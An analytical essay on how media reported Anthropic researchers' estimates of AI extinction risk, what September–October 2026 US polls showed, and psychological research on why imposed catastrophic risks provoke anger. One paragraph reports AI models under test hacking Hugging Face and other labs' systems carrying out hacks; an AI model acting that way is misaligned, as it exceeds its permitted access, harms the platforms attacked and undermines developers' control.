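Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was more careful than most. She distinguished Coxon's argument from the popular summary of it and pointed out that he had not called the companies' safety work fake. But she also wrote that Hubinger had accepted, as a good enough reason to keep working there, the argument that a company must continue because its rivals will, while Coxon had not. Hubinger's posts don't contain that argument. Stanciuc inferred that he accepted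 it because he hadn't left.

This is an understandable inference, and in ordinary life often a correct one. If a bus driver says the brakes may fail and then pulls out of the depot, his passengers don't need to hear him add that he accepts the risk. But Marks's post shows how the inference can go wrong. A safety researcher may stay because he thinks the danger would be greater without him, while also wishing that the company would stop. He is then more like a mechanic who stays on the bus to work on the brakes. (Whether he is right that his work helps is another matter, which critics dispute.)

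The speaker's rank also matters. Stanciuc calls Hubinger "a serving executive" and Asianet Newsable's headline uses "Exec", whereas Hindustan Times describes him as a team lead. An executive who decides what the company builds and goes ahead despite naming a 10% risk accepts that risk on the company's behalf and imposes it on everyone else. A team lead in safety research contributes to the company's work but probably doesn't decide whether to train the next model. By calling Hubinger an executive, journalists made his estimate look more like a statement of company policy.

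Other outlets emphasized that he stayed. The summary line of Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* includes "His colleague who still works there agreed." The New Republic put "Fun!" beneath the headline *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. "Admit" implies a confession, and "casually" suggests that the speakers didn't much mind. Neither word fits Marks, who wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down". According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's public share sale.

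### What the headlines kept

In his posts, Hubinger gave a probability and a time period, said the estimate was his own, and described the risk from present models as low. A headline writer could omit any of these four qualifications.

The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, included the probability and the speaker. The article gave the period the estimate covered in its first sentence but left out the remark about present models. The BBC reported much the same information and included that remark, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

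TRT Haber's headline translates as "The probability that AI 'could kill all humans' is more than 10 percent". It reads like a measurement because it doesn't mention a speaker or a time frame. BOL News' headline, "Anthropic researcher warns AI could wipe out human within a decade", includes both but omits the probability, so readers had to open the article to find out how likely the researcher thought this was.

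Exame's *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude* (2026), from Brazil, changed Hubinger's statement in two ways. The article's text attributed the estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction to Anthropic's researchers, and made it conditional on AI developing into superintelligence. Hubinger had said "we" only about the belief that AI could kill everyone. He switched to "I personally" for the number, which was unconditional. If he thinks superintelligence is only 50% likely within ten years, and that nearly all the danger comes from it, a 10% overall risk means about a 20% risk if somebody builds it. Exame therefore attributed a lower estimate to him than the one he gave, and attributed an estimate to his colleagues that they hadn't given.

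In their posts, Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The phrases are easy to confuse, but the periods end about six years apart. TRT Haber reported both as ten years.

The Associated Press was the most restrained. MPR News carried its report as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), a headline that mentions neither extinction nor a percentage. The headline was not exaggerated, but a reader would not have guessed from it that the warning was about the death of everyone on Earth.

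None of these headlines mentioned that Hubinger considers present models a low risk. He had put this in an addition to his main post, where journalists could easily leave it out. An ordinary chatbot user would probably ask about the risk from present models first.

### What Americans told pollsters in September

Pollsters soon asked Americans about the danger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First survey for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey, mostly in words instead of percentages, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* carries Reuters' account of its own poll with Ipsos. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the university's results, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About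 AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample and dates.

| Pollster | Dates in September 2026 | Adults | Danger | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity: 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate | 48% would pause, 31% would continue |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most would slow down, very few would stop completely |
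| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 | 1,277 | 73% worry that companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 55% call slowing down good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 30% would stop until somebody can evaluate safety, 47% would slow down |

The three risk levels in the Politico row add up to 63%. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported this as fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported it as terror. But the answers to Public First's poll describe how large people think the risk is, not how they feel about it. Someone can consider a risk moderate without being afraid of it. More than a third of the 63% chose "moderate", which is as vague as the "serious possibility" that misled Kent's readers.

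The 17% who chose "almost certain" were far more pessimistic than Hubinger. Some may believe that humanity is doomed. Others may have picked the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI, and this can't be ruled out because the question didn't use percentages.

Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, probably in part because its question was easier to agree with. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably say they were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than AI systems escaping human control, which Hubinger and Coxon warned about.

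The answers on pace also depended on the options each poll offered. Public First offered two, and 48% preferred to pause. Quinnipiac offered four, including slowing down, and only 30% wanted to stop, even though the stop would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News found that very few respondents would stop AI completely, and most thought America needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. People can consistently want AI development to slow down and want America to stay ahead, but a government might struggle to deliver both.

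More people supported rules than supported any particular pace of development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first.

### Sincere but not trusted

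Quinnipiac also asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% had a lot of trust and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. If a developer tried to reassure the public that a 10% risk was being managed well, about three-quarters of the audience would have little or no trust in AI company leaders.

Despite this distrust, about half of Politico's respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe it, while 26% said that the warnings are marketing. If 50% of Americans think the leaders are sincere and 74% don't trust them, at least 24% must hold both views, since the two figures add up to 124%. The true overlap could be much larger.

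For these people, candour doesn't repair trust. They can believe an executive who says her product might kill everyone and think worse of her because she keeps making it. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing has attracted more commentary, but it was the minority view in this poll. A company that works only to prove its staff are sincere would be addressing the smaller group.

The polls don't show how many people reason this way. Someone who has never heard of Hubinger might distrust AI companies because of lost jobs, chatbots for children or the price of electricity.

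### Earlier polls

Before September 2026, many people were already concerned about extinction from AI. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 18% of adult citizens were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, while 10% thought it impossible. YouGov had reworded and reordered an earlier questionnaire to avoid suggesting that AI could end humanity, but the answers were almost identical.

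On 20 November that year, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". This time 18% were very concerned and 25% were somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* describes a survey of 1,110 adults about a year later, in which the combined share had fallen from 43% to 36%. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, the share was 49%.

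YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* human survival, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between YouGov's 36% and Quinnipiac's 73%, less than two years later, is a change of mind. In response to a broader question early in 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

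YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Any explanation of rising concern therefore has to account for why conservatives' concern barely changed, even though they heard many of the same warnings.

Several other findings from September also resemble earlier ones. In October 2025, Android Central covered a Yahoo and YouGov survey under the headline *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, which is similar to the headlines about the Politico poll. The same month, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. An Economist and YouGov poll in May 2026 found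 that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's 77% for slowing or stopping is a little higher than either figure, but the questions were different.

Trust was also low before the posts. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. That is close to the 24% who told Quinnipiac that they trusted the leaders of AI companies, though "businesses" includes any shop or bank that uses AI.

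Most people who believed in the danger did not make it a top priority, either. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter who ranks AI third behind prices and healthcare may care a good deal about it. The result fits what Coleman and colleagues found when they asked people to rank extinction from AI against other problems.

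### Why the posts cannot explain the polls by themselves

The best evidence of an effect would come from one pollster asking the same question, in the same words, shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Reuters and Ipsos come closest. In August, 36% of their respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% did, the highest share since they began asking in March. But the September poll has a margin of error of three points. If the August sample was of similar size, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so there may have been no rise.

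Quinnipiac asked Americans over a longer interval whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, 53% did. The large increase had come earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic was talking about Coxon.

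Neither question mentions extinction, so the answers might not show a real change in beliefs about it. People may have become more worried about extinction without thinking that AI was doing more damage to society now. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe, so a week of such headlines probably affected at least some people.

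Even a clear rise could have several causes. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own systems had carried out hacks. CBS News covered these incidents in the same article as Hubinger's estimate, and Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI can go rogue. Someone who told a pollster in September that they were worried might have read the posts, the news about the hacks, or both. The hacks may also have made the posts more believable and therefore more alarming.

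Calls for a slowdown were another cause. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help pace the development of automated AI research. In late August, according to TheWrap, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and over 100 other companies called for joint preparation for superintelligence. By the time Politico published its poll, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all spoken in favour of slowing down. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, and 55% said slowing down would be good. This support is unsurprising, since the companies themselves appeared to be asking for a slowdown.

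Political events could also raise concern among one party's voters and limit it among the other's. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, President Trump dismissed the warnings, and communities fought over new data centres before the midterm elections. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was wider on support for a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured.

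### October

A month after the posts, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the survey, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The 64% is lower than the 71% in May's Economist and YouGov poll, but this is poor evidence that people had become less worried, because different pollsters ran the two surveys.

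ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran the most detailed October poll, surveying 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Democrats were again more worried about extinction than Republicans, by 40% to 24%.

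In Politico's September poll, 37% had called the risk significant or almost certain, perhaps the nearest equivalent to ABC's "high risk". The fall from 37% to 33% might mean that alarm was fading, but it might equally come from the change of wording. The two polls suggest that about a third of Americans still saw a serious danger of extinction five weeks after the posts, but they can't show how many of them would have said the same in August.

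Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), published on 20 October, describes a Chapman University survey in which AI entered the public's ten greatest fears for the first time. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third, and harm to the economy seventh. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before Coxon and Hubinger's posts, so the posts could not have influenced the results.

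## Why accepting a catastrophic risk for others provokes strong reactions

Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has a reason to be afraid, but she will be angry only if she thinks somebody is doing wrong. Psychologists and legal scholars have proposed several explanations for this kind of anger. These explanations come from studies of car makers, hospital managers and airbags, so applying them to AI developers takes some care.

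### Voluntariness and dread

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that a society gradually settles on levels of risk it finds acceptable, so accident statistics would show what people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as hunting, skiing and supplying electricity. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when somebody else imposes them.

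Taken literally, this would mean that a person willing to run a 10% risk of death for some great benefit would let others impose only a 0.01% risk on her for the same benefit. Starr's data came from much smaller risks, so that figure isn't reliable here. But the comparison shows how an executive who would sincerely take the gamble herself could badly misjudge how the public will see it.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged Starr's method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which undermines the assumption that people accept whatever risks they live with. They held involuntary risks to a stricter standard, but they did the same for risks that were unfamiliar or hard to control, and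 many involuntary risks are both.

Slovic extended this work to 81 hazards in *Perception of Risk* (1987). People tended to see the same hazards as involuntary, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who gained and who was endangered. Slovic called this cluster "dread". The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later objected that such patterns look strong because researchers average many people's ratings, and that they predict one person's judgement much less well.

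Extinction from AI has every feature in Slovic's cluster, so his work may help explain why a large majority of Americans told Quinnipiac that they wanted independent safety standards. It explains anger less well, because the risk from a large asteroid would also be involuntary, uncontrollable and catastrophic, but people wouldn't be angry with the astronomer who announced it.

### Weighing lives against money

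A taboo trade-off is a choice that weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against money or convenience. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, argue that people see even making the comparison as a betrayal. On this view, a father who works out what price he would take for his daughter has failed her, even if he turns the money down.

They tested this on 228 people, who read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. In another, two equally sick boys needed the only available liver. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it hard and thought for a long time. The table shows their average outrage at him on a scale from 1 to 7.

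| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: he spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: he saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or another boy: he saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny or another boy: he saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

People were angrier with Robert if he thought for a long time before choosing between Johnny and the money, even if he saved the boy. If he had to choose between two boys, thinking for a long time made people less angry, because a careful decision showed respect for both.

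People may have had a sensible reason to react this way. If Robert needed a long time to decide whether Johnny was worth a million dollars, he probably came close to letting him die, and might let him die next time. Tetlock and colleagues varied difficulty and speed together, so we can't tell from their results which one mattered.

How people react to an AI developer accepting the risk depends largely on what they think it is weighing against their lives. A long and thoughtful account of how the company reached its decision could make them angrier if they think it is weighing profit, but could reassure them if they think it is weighing the lives of people whom AI might save from disease. A later review, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once it is redescribed as a routine or tragic one. The hospital story could easily be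 redescribed in this way, since better equipment and doctors would presumably save other patients. Misleading redescriptions can also work, so calming an audience doesn't show that the new description is true.

People also disagree about what is taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling votes, organs and the right to adopt orphans. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. Although the sample included only 12 libertarians, the result suggests that staff at a company where everybody talks about expected value may not notice that outsiders find such talk offensive.

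In the hospital experiment, Johnny was already ill, and Robert could only rescue him or fail to. An AI developer helps to create the danger, which most people would consider worse. People may therefore react more strongly to a developer who appears to trade lives for money than participants did to Robert.

### Knowing about a risk and going ahead

Ford is the best-known example of a company condemned for weighing the cost of a safer design against the cost of injuries. In the popular story, Ford knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. It supposedly left the tank unchanged because it calculated that compensating burn victims would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer design.

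In 1972, a car ran into the back of a Ford Pinto on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and seriously injuring her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the lower award in 1981, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In a memo, Ford had estimated that a design change would cost $137.5 million and bring $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each death by burning at $200,000.

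The memo dealt with fires after cars roll over, not the accident that injured Grimshaw, and Ford wrote it because it expected a federal safety rule. Viscusi explains this in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), drawing on the law professor Gary Schwartz, who corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo also can't have been about the Pinto alone. At $11 per vehicle, the memo's $137.5 million would pay for changes to 12.5 million vehicles, but Ford's later recall of the Pinto and a sister model covered about 1.4 million.

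By some measures, the Pinto was also no more dangerous than other small cars. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year for every million Pintos on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. But in a later comparison, its rate of deaths in rear-end fires was about 22% higher than that of other small cars, though the Volkswagen Beetle distorted this comparison because its fuel tank wasn't at the back. The Chevrolet Vega also passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed. Schwartz's correction therefore shows that the memo doesn't prove what people think it proves, but it doesn't show that Ford's design was good.

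In the popular story, someone knew that customers would burn, put a price on the harm and went ahead. The story has lasted partly because it gives people a clear reason to be angry.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether people punish companies for making such calculations. He gave 489 jury-eligible Americans different versions of a case about deaths caused by a car's electrical system. In the versions compared here, a better design would have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much. Another 206 people took part in a follow-up study. The table gives the results as Viscusi reported them in 2015.

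| What the company did before rejecting the safer design | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis and thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared cost and benefit, valuing a life at $800,000 | No clear change | $3.5 million |
| Compared cost and benefit, valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator then did | No reduction | $10 million |
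| Ignored an analysis by one of its engineers | 89% | $3 million |
| Made an analysis, and explained that similar ones had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

Three of the four companies that had done an analysis received larger median penalties than the company that had not. The fourth, which explained the good its other analyses had done, received the same median penalty as the company without an analysis. Viscusi originally wrote that an analysis also made people more likely to award punitive damages, but his 2015 account reports no such change. Neither account suggests that an analysis by itself protected a company.

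The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doing an analysis, though. The company that did no analysis also thought the danger was insignificant, so participants may have penalized it less because it didn't know that people would probably die. The median award was still $3 million when the company did an analysis but ignored it, which supports this reading. Jurors in a real trial over a General Motors fuel tank kept saying afterward that "they knew".

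The award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million when the company placed a higher value on life, and knowledge can't explain that increase. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. If he is right, taking safety more seriously led to a larger penalty for the company.

An AI developer who says "10%" resembles the companies that analysed the risk, so the experiment suggests that this developer could well face more anger than one who says nothing, even if both ran the same risk. But mock jurors know that somebody has died, which makes a safety improvement look cheap in retrospect, whereas people judging an AI developer don't know whether a catastrophe will happen.

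### Betrayal by a protector

People react especially badly when someone who should have protected them harms them. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied this in 2003 (described in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015). Participants chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. In a serious accident, the driver of one car had a 2% risk of dying. In the other car, the risk was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the force of the airbag would kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

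The second car was safer, with a total risk of 1.01%, but participants tended to prefer the first, accepting nearly twice the chance of dying to avoid being killed by an airbag. Koehler and Gershoff also found that people judge a betrayal to be worse when the person responsible had a duty to protect them. For example, treason by an army officer seemed worse than treason by an orchestra conductor.

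A company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals takes on something like the officer's role. People who hear its researchers say that its product might kill everybody may be angrier with it than with a rival that never promised to be careful. They might even prefer a more dangerous rival, as participants preferred the more dangerous car. No study seems to have tested this on AI companies, and people who never saw the company as a protector have no reason to feel betrayed.

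*Safety First?*, a follow-up by Koehler and Gershoff, found that fewer people chose the more dangerous option when the device caused harm by failing to act, when they saw pictures that made the risk easier to grasp, or when they were choosing for someone else. This suggests part of the original reaction was emotional. It also means people might be less angry at a company that failed to prevent a catastrophe than at one whose own model caused it.

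Economists have found a similar reaction in games played for money. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues report in *Betrayal Aversion* that people are generally less willing to take a risk when the outcome depends on another person than when it depends on chance, even if the odds are identical. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* argues that a general dislike of losses could explain part of the difference in such studies. Its own experiment isolated betrayal more carefully and still found a substantial effect.

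Not everybody reacts this way. Aimone and colleagues measured this reaction in each of 56 students and found that 45% demanded better odds to trust a person than to trust chance, 32% demanded the reverse, and the rest treated the two alike. On average, the students wanted a success rate of 53.5% from a person and 49.4% from chance. A difference of four percentage points in a game for about ten dollars can't explain much public anger, although people may feel betrayal far more strongly when their lives are at stake.

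### Warning about a danger while creating it

Most people would stop doing something if they believed it might kill everyone. So when an executive says that AI might do so and her company keeps building it, listeners may conclude that she doesn't mean what she says and perhaps wants her product to sound powerful, or that she does mean it and is reckless. In Politico's September poll, more people thought such warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing.

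The listener doesn't have to believe the estimate to be angry. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the Anthropic researchers' posts the next day. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. He is furious anyway, because the companies claim to be building something that could kill everyone and continue to build it. (He also thinks unsupervised agents with hacking tools could do a lot of damage without being superintelligent, so his anger is partly about ordinary harm.)

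Newport also writes that the employees "declared that they have no interest in stopping". Neither Evan Hubinger nor Samuel Marks, the two he quotes, wrote that in the posts. Newport, like some of the journalists who covered the posts, seems to have inferred the employees' attitude from the fact that they still work there.

Jillian Jordan and colleagues, in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), found that people dislike hypocrites mainly because they give a false impression of their own virtue. People did not harshly judge someone who condemned a misdeed but admitted to committing it. This suggests that an executive who says "this is dangerous and I am doing it" should be judged leniently, since she isn't deceiving anyone. But the study dealt with everyday wrongs, and honesty may not excuse endangering everyone on Earth. If the executive's admission makes people angrier, they probably object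 mainly to what she does rather than to hypocrisy.

### The possibility that only the outcome matters

All these explanations depend on people caring about who accepts the risk and why. A simpler rival explanation is that people picture everyone dying, are horrified, and pay little attention to anything else, including the probability. On this view, a company head gets a stronger reaction than a professor only because more people hear her.

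The main evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a 2001 paper by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

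The students paid eighteen times as much to avoid a nearly certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a nearly certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong emotion. Another possible reason is that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, while a shock has no obvious price to multiply.

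In another of their experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was only 1%. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 published findings, tried this on thousands of people and did not find the same reversal. The project didn't repeat the experiment with shocks, but the failed replication is a reason for caution about the general theory.

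When an outcome frightens people, they can react to how bad it is and pay little attention to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect". For his 2002 article "Probability Neglect", he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median student offered $25 to remove a risk of one in a million and $100 to remove a risk of one in 100,000. When he described it gruesomely, the median was $100 for both risks. If people respond to extinction in the same way, a developer who lowers her estimate of the risk from 20% to 2% may not make them any less upset.

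People clearly react to more than the outcome, though. In the hospital experiment, Johnny survived whether Robert decided quickly or slowly, but outrage was more than twice as high when he decided slowly. In Viscusi's experiment, the expected deaths were the same in every version in the table, yet the median penalty varied tenfold. Extinction is so much worse than either outcome that it might make such differences negligible, but no experiment has shown that it does.

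Someone who objects to the lack of consent may understand the figure and be just as angry at a lower one, so indifference to the figure doesn't prove probability neglect.

### Errors or sound moral judgements

Sunstein thinks that many of these reactions come from moral rules of thumb that usually work well but sometimes fail. One such rule is to condemn anyone who knowingly causes a death. It is an excellent rule for judging murderers, but it can mislead people judging a car maker, because no maker can sell millions of cars without knowing that some people will die in them. Another rule is to avoid safety products that can themselves cause harm. This is usually sensible, but in his example of choosing an airbag, it nearly doubles the chance of dying.

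In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accept that people use such rules but disagree with Sunstein about when the rules lead to mistakes. They suggest it may be reasonable to avoid a safety product that might betray its user. This view is defensible if being killed by one's own airbag is worse than being killed by the crash, but it would have to be much worse to justify accepting an extra 1% chance of death to avoid a 0.01% chance of betrayal.

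Viscusi attributed the mock jurors' hostility partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Robert MacCoun replies that it isn't clear that hindsight bias, as psychologists define it, explains the results, since all participants knew about the deaths whichever version they read. Viscusi also presented no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that some of the results may reflect a bias, but others may reflect a basic conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice.

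Comparing jurors with judges doesn't settle whether the public's strong reactions to risk come from mistakes or from different values. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, reports that judges were less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk and less inclined to demand zero risk. However, according to MacCoun, Richard Lempert argued that an earlier comparison showed roughly equal hindsight bias in the two groups after allowing for differences in method. Even where judges do differ from the public, the reason may be that they share more of the economists' values.

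The reaction seems most clearly mistaken when people punish a company for having thought about a risk. A car maker that values life at $3 million takes more precautions than one that values it at $800,000, so it makes no sense to fine the first company nearly three times as much. Such punishment can also be dangerous if it discourages companies from discussing risks openly. Viscusi describes how General Motors, after losing several cases in which its own risk analyses were used against it, developed a culture in which officials avoided the word "defect" and nodded at safety proposals that nobody meant to carry out. He suspects that fear of lawsuits contributed but concedes that nobody has established the link. AI developers could stop publishing their risk estimates for the same reason.

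But the public can rightly object to a decision for the wrong reason. In 1973, a General Motors engineer calculated that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth only $2.20 per new car, while moving the fuel tank would cost $8.59. After a crash burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu, a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages (later cut to about $1 billion), and one juror complained that the company saw people as "just like numbers". Viscusi thinks the engineer's only mistake was to value lives too low. Using economists' standard value for a life at the time of the trial, he puts the benefit of moving the tank at $77 a car, about nine times the cost. The jurors rejected weighing lives against costs, but they agreed with Viscusi that General Motors should have moved the tank.

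The argument that the reaction is justified rests on consent and on who gains and who loses. Viscusi defends companies that trade safety against cost by pointing out that informed customers also accept more risk for a lower price, for example when they buy an ordinary car instead of a Hummer. He limits this defense to risks that fall on the people in the transaction, and accepts that hazards such as pollution need regulation. Extinction from AI would be more like pollution, because it would kill people who had never used an AI model, and customers can't consent for them.

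Economists' methods also put a very high price on such a risk. In 2013, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.1 million, based on studies of how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. That corresponds to $910 a year for a risk of one in 10,000. Scaled proportionally, a 1% yearly risk of death would correspond to $91,000 a year per person, or about $31 trillion a year for the 340 million people in the United States, which is roughly the country's annual output. People would probably demand more than a proportional sum for such a large risk, and the calculation leaves out the rest of the world and all future generations. AI's benefits might be large enough to justify the risk, but someone would have to show that they are.

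The head of an AI company chose to take part in building AI, and she stands to gain far more than most people if things go well. She would also die with everyone else in a catastrophe, which is some defence against the charge of selfishness.

It is harder to say whether someone deserves extra blame for knowing about a risk. Criminal law usually treats knowingly endangering others as worse than carelessly failing to notice the danger, and few people would call that a bias. But a company can avoid knowing by not asking, so a fair critic would blame a developer who refuses to estimate the risk at least as much as one who estimates it and says so. If her anger would vanish once the company stopped mentioning the danger, it is misdirected, because the company would still be imposing the risk.

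### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment would have to vary both the stated probability and the speaker's conduct, because varying only one would leave several explanations possible. Participants could read about the head of an AI company who says that AI might kill everyone within ten years. Some would see no probability, some 1% and some 20%. In each group, half would read that her company is still building more capable models, and half that it stopped a year ago.

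All participants would also read that the danger comes from the whole industry and that other companies will carry on whatever the company head does. Otherwise, people might be angrier at a head who continues just because they think she makes the catastrophe more likely. The researchers would then measure each participant's fear, anger at the head, belief in her sincerity and own estimate of the risk. They could also offer participants a real petition to sign. The explanations predict different patterns of anger.

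| What drives the anger | 20% compared with 1% | Continuing compared with stopping | A figure compared with none, if she continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome alone | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| The amount of risk she imposes | More anger if she continues | More anger, especially at 20% | Depends on what people had assumed |
| Imposing any such risk without consent | Little difference | More anger, about equally at 1% and 20% | Little difference |
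| Knowing about the risk and going ahead | Little difference | More anger | More anger, because she has evidently thought about it |
| Conflict between word and deed | More anger if she continues | More anger or less belief in her sincerity | More anger or less belief in her sincerity |

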